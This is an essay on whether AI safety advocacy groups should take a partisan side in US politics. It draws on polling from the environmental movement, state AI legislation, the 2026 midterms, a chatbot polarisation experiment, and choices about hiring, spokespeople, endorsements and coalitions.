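Jeffrey Heninger argues that environmentalists did not gain public support or get more laws passed by becoming partisan. In 1990, more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next two decades, Republican support fell steeply while Democratic support barely changed, so overall support declined. Heninger also counted major environmental laws and amendments since 1945 and found that Congress passed most of them between the 1960s and the 1980s. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties. Between 1989 and 2001, the United States signed four more that the Senate never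 approved.

The opinion data are stronger evidence than the count of laws. The early laws set up a system that later governments could use and amend, so Congress had less need to pass new ones. In the count, the Inflation Reduction Act also has the same weight as any other law. Democrats passed this climate spending law alone in 2022. Republicans later repealed part of it, but the factories and wind farms that companies had already built remained.

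Some AI safety advocates think partisan support is worth having because a committed party can pass major policies when it has a majority and still obstruct bad ones when it doesn't. With control of Congress, Democrats can hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without Republican help. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler quote the Democratic senator Ed Markey promising technology executives many subpoenas. Democratic legislatures in California and New York have also passed laws on advanced AI.

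Democrats can't pass a federal safety law the way they passed the climate spending. An executive order probably wouldn't last. Joe Biden signed one on AI in 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Groups that care mainly about state laws or investigations can accept a partisan strategy more easily than groups that want Congress to require safety tests.

### Would it help to stay quiet?

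Some advocates expect AI to become partisan by 2028 whatever they do, because American parties fight over any issue that voters care about. They recommend delaying public attention and passing bills quietly while neither party has much to gain from a fight. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also doubts that attention helps. His *Seductive Salience* predicts that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI".

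Evidence from state legislatures partly supports this view. Legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, some with strong support from both parties, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) finds signs that such cooperation has become rarer since. But attention isn't the only possible cause. The researchers surveyed 129 state legislators and examined debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can make an AI bill partisan: rival definitions of the problem, the type of regulation, who takes part in the debate, and which part of government handles the bill. Advocates can influence some of these without avoiding publicity.

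The environmental record also fits poorly with the theory that public attention divides the parties. Heninger found that mentions of acid rain, ozone, deforestation and endangered species in books peaked in the early 1990s, then fell while the parties were dividing. Books are a crude measure of public attention, but if attention had driven the split, it should have been rising. The Senate also voted 99 to 1 to let states keep their AI laws, even after weeks of public argument.

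*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries on political messages about AI's effects on the economy. The messages shifted policy preferences in the expected directions, but made people less willing to take political action and less supportive of the most extreme petitions. These results are evidence against the idea that politicising AI always polarises people. They are also discouraging for anyone planning a mass campaign, though messages about catastrophe might have different effects from economic ones.

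By November 2026, many voters said that AI and data centres had affected their vote, so advocates can't keep the whole subject out of public debate. They might still be able to do so for a technical measure, such as a rule on reporting safety incidents. But private negotiations favour whoever has the most lobbyists. A senator who expects AI companies to fund an opponent may also want public support before backing the measure.

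### Should groups refuse every second cause?

One advocate argues that people who work on AI risk should campaign for whatever the cause requires, including chip controls, liability rules and treaties, but say nothing in public about immigration, housing or the Middle East. The advocate imagines an astronomer who has discovered an asteroid that may hit the Earth and who posts about zoning reform between television interviews. People would wonder how worried the astronomer really was, and those who disagreed with her about zoning might stop listening.

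This rule is sensible for an organisation's official positions. The evidence that unrelated causes drove Republicans away from environmentalism is weak, but an AI group would lose little by not endorsing an immigration policy. Applying the rule to employees' personal accounts would have more drawbacks, because some good candidates would refuse the job and others would resent being told what they could say outside work. A group could reasonably restrict only the personal accounts of its leaders and spokespeople, since outsiders are most likely to assume that they speak for the group.

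The harder cases are problems that AI itself causes. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance are connected to extreme risks and may lead people to take those risks seriously. This is plausible, since a rule that makes companies test whether a model can hack a bank would also help against a larger attack. But a group that wants Republican allies would lose fewer of them by adding cybersecurity to its agenda than by adding inequality, which divides the parties much more.

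### A home on the left or the right

The case for aligning with the left became stronger in November. Miller and colleagues describe Democrats who won after campaigning against technology companies and data centres, though many would have won anyway in a wave year. Two of the new House members, Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, designed major state AI laws, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Some people in the AI safety movement also think the movement was wrong to keep its distance from the left. They believe closer ties would have made safety researchers warier of joining AI companies and contributing to the race between them.

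Others reply that much of the left is worried about different harms from AI. People who think AI is an overhyped product that will mostly produce scams and fake images have little reason to prepare for systems that escape human control. They may vote for the same bill as AI risk groups, but they could trade away its provisions on catastrophic harm to save the ones they care about.

A conservative AI risk group would have access to the president. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Humans First, which organised the letter, had originally planned a broader coalition. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes its March meeting in New York, where conservatives joined organisers such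 as Jeremy Ornstein, known from the Sunrise Movement, a progressive climate group. A month later Humans First became a conservative organisation led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran.

Kremer said the joint group failed because left and right "operate in completely different ways", including in the words they use. One failure in a month proves little, but it suggests that activists may find it harder to work in the same organisation than to agree on a demand. Separate groups can each speak naturally to their own side, but they can also look like a front. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, and some Trump allies wondered whether wealthy donors were using the group to disguise their own campaign. Kremer said that it was independent by the time she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz.

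Trump did not do what the letter asked and still opposes binding rules. His party has also lost both chambers of Congress, so a movement with allies only on the right would now have little influence there.

### Do unexpected messengers change minds?

Listeners might be more receptive to a Republican who warns about AI, or a Democrat who defends a Republican's bill, because they don't expect either. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 1,983 American adults. Each participant discussed a political issue of their choice with an AI chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a Democrat or a Republican, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

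Participants initially rated their own party about 47.5 points warmer than the other. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, mainly by making them feel warmer towards the other party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced the gap by 3.1 points, mostly by making them feel colder towards their own party.

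None of the conversations measurably changed people's views on the issue. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, almost all the effects had disappeared. Participants also found the unexpected conversations less satisfying.

This is only indirect evidence about hiring. A Republican employee who raises AI risk with sceptical Republican aides resembles the chatbot that disagreed with its own side, which persuaded nobody. But an employee has years to build trust, can help draft a bill and knows whom to call. The experiment on Republicans' climate videos is somewhat more relevant because the speakers changed other Republicans' beliefs, but it also tested public messages.

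Practitioners are more confident. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, an account of briefings with Republican policymakers, recommends "genuine conservatives" over people who pretend to be conservative. Its writers saw themselves as credible conservative-leaning voices, so they had some interest in this conclusion. *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, suggests that people say publicly when they agree with the other side, so that others who privately agree realise they are not alone. They did not test the idea, and they were writing about the dispute between researchers focused on AI's present harms and those focused on future catastrophe.

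### What a director can choose

The easiest change in recruitment is to advertise more widely. A director can send vacancies to alumni of the conservative fellowships and to former Republican aides without asking any applicant how they vote. This takes longer than hiring through friends, and candidates with experience in Congress may need more training in AI. A party quota would be riskier, partly because the law in Washington, DC, forbids employers to discriminate by political affiliation. If a group can make only one hire from these networks, the obvious choice is a job that involves regular meetings with congressional offices, because a conservative who studies neural networks would make the staff more balanced but would not bring the group closer to Republican senators.

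A conservative spokesperson needs enough freedom to be believable. That person may criticise a bill the group supports, defend the president or object to state AI laws. A director who can't tolerate this should work with an independent conservative group instead, and accept less control over the message. Either way, the group should say who pays for the work, because critics will probably find out.

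Endorsements have the clearest financial cost. Fortune (2026) reports that pro-AI-safety super PACs spent $19 million supporting Bores in his New York primary. He lost to Micah Lasher, who promised to pursue the same AI regulation and said he would not take his cues from either side's donors. Transformer reports that the money also let Bores's opponents describe him as beholden to billionaires. Research groups registered as charities avoid this problem because federal tax law bars them from endorsing candidates. A group that can endorse could promise to support any incumbent, of either party, who votes for its main bill. That would give Republicans a reason to risk voting for it, but the group would sometimes have to help a Republican hold a seat that Democrats need for a majority, which would anger its Democratic allies.

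The last choice is how to handle departures, both of employees from the group and of the group from coalitions. About 85% of the right-leaning people in the 2022 survey of effective altruists could not be matched to a response in 2024, compared with 75% of those who leaned left. This is weak evidence that conservatives leave more often, because only 79 respondents leaned right and some may have just skipped the later survey. But a group can easily ask departing staff whether politics played a part. It can also decide in advance what would make it leave a coalition, such as a joint statement on immigration. It would lose some allies and perhaps a donor by leaving, but its conservative members may leave if it stays.
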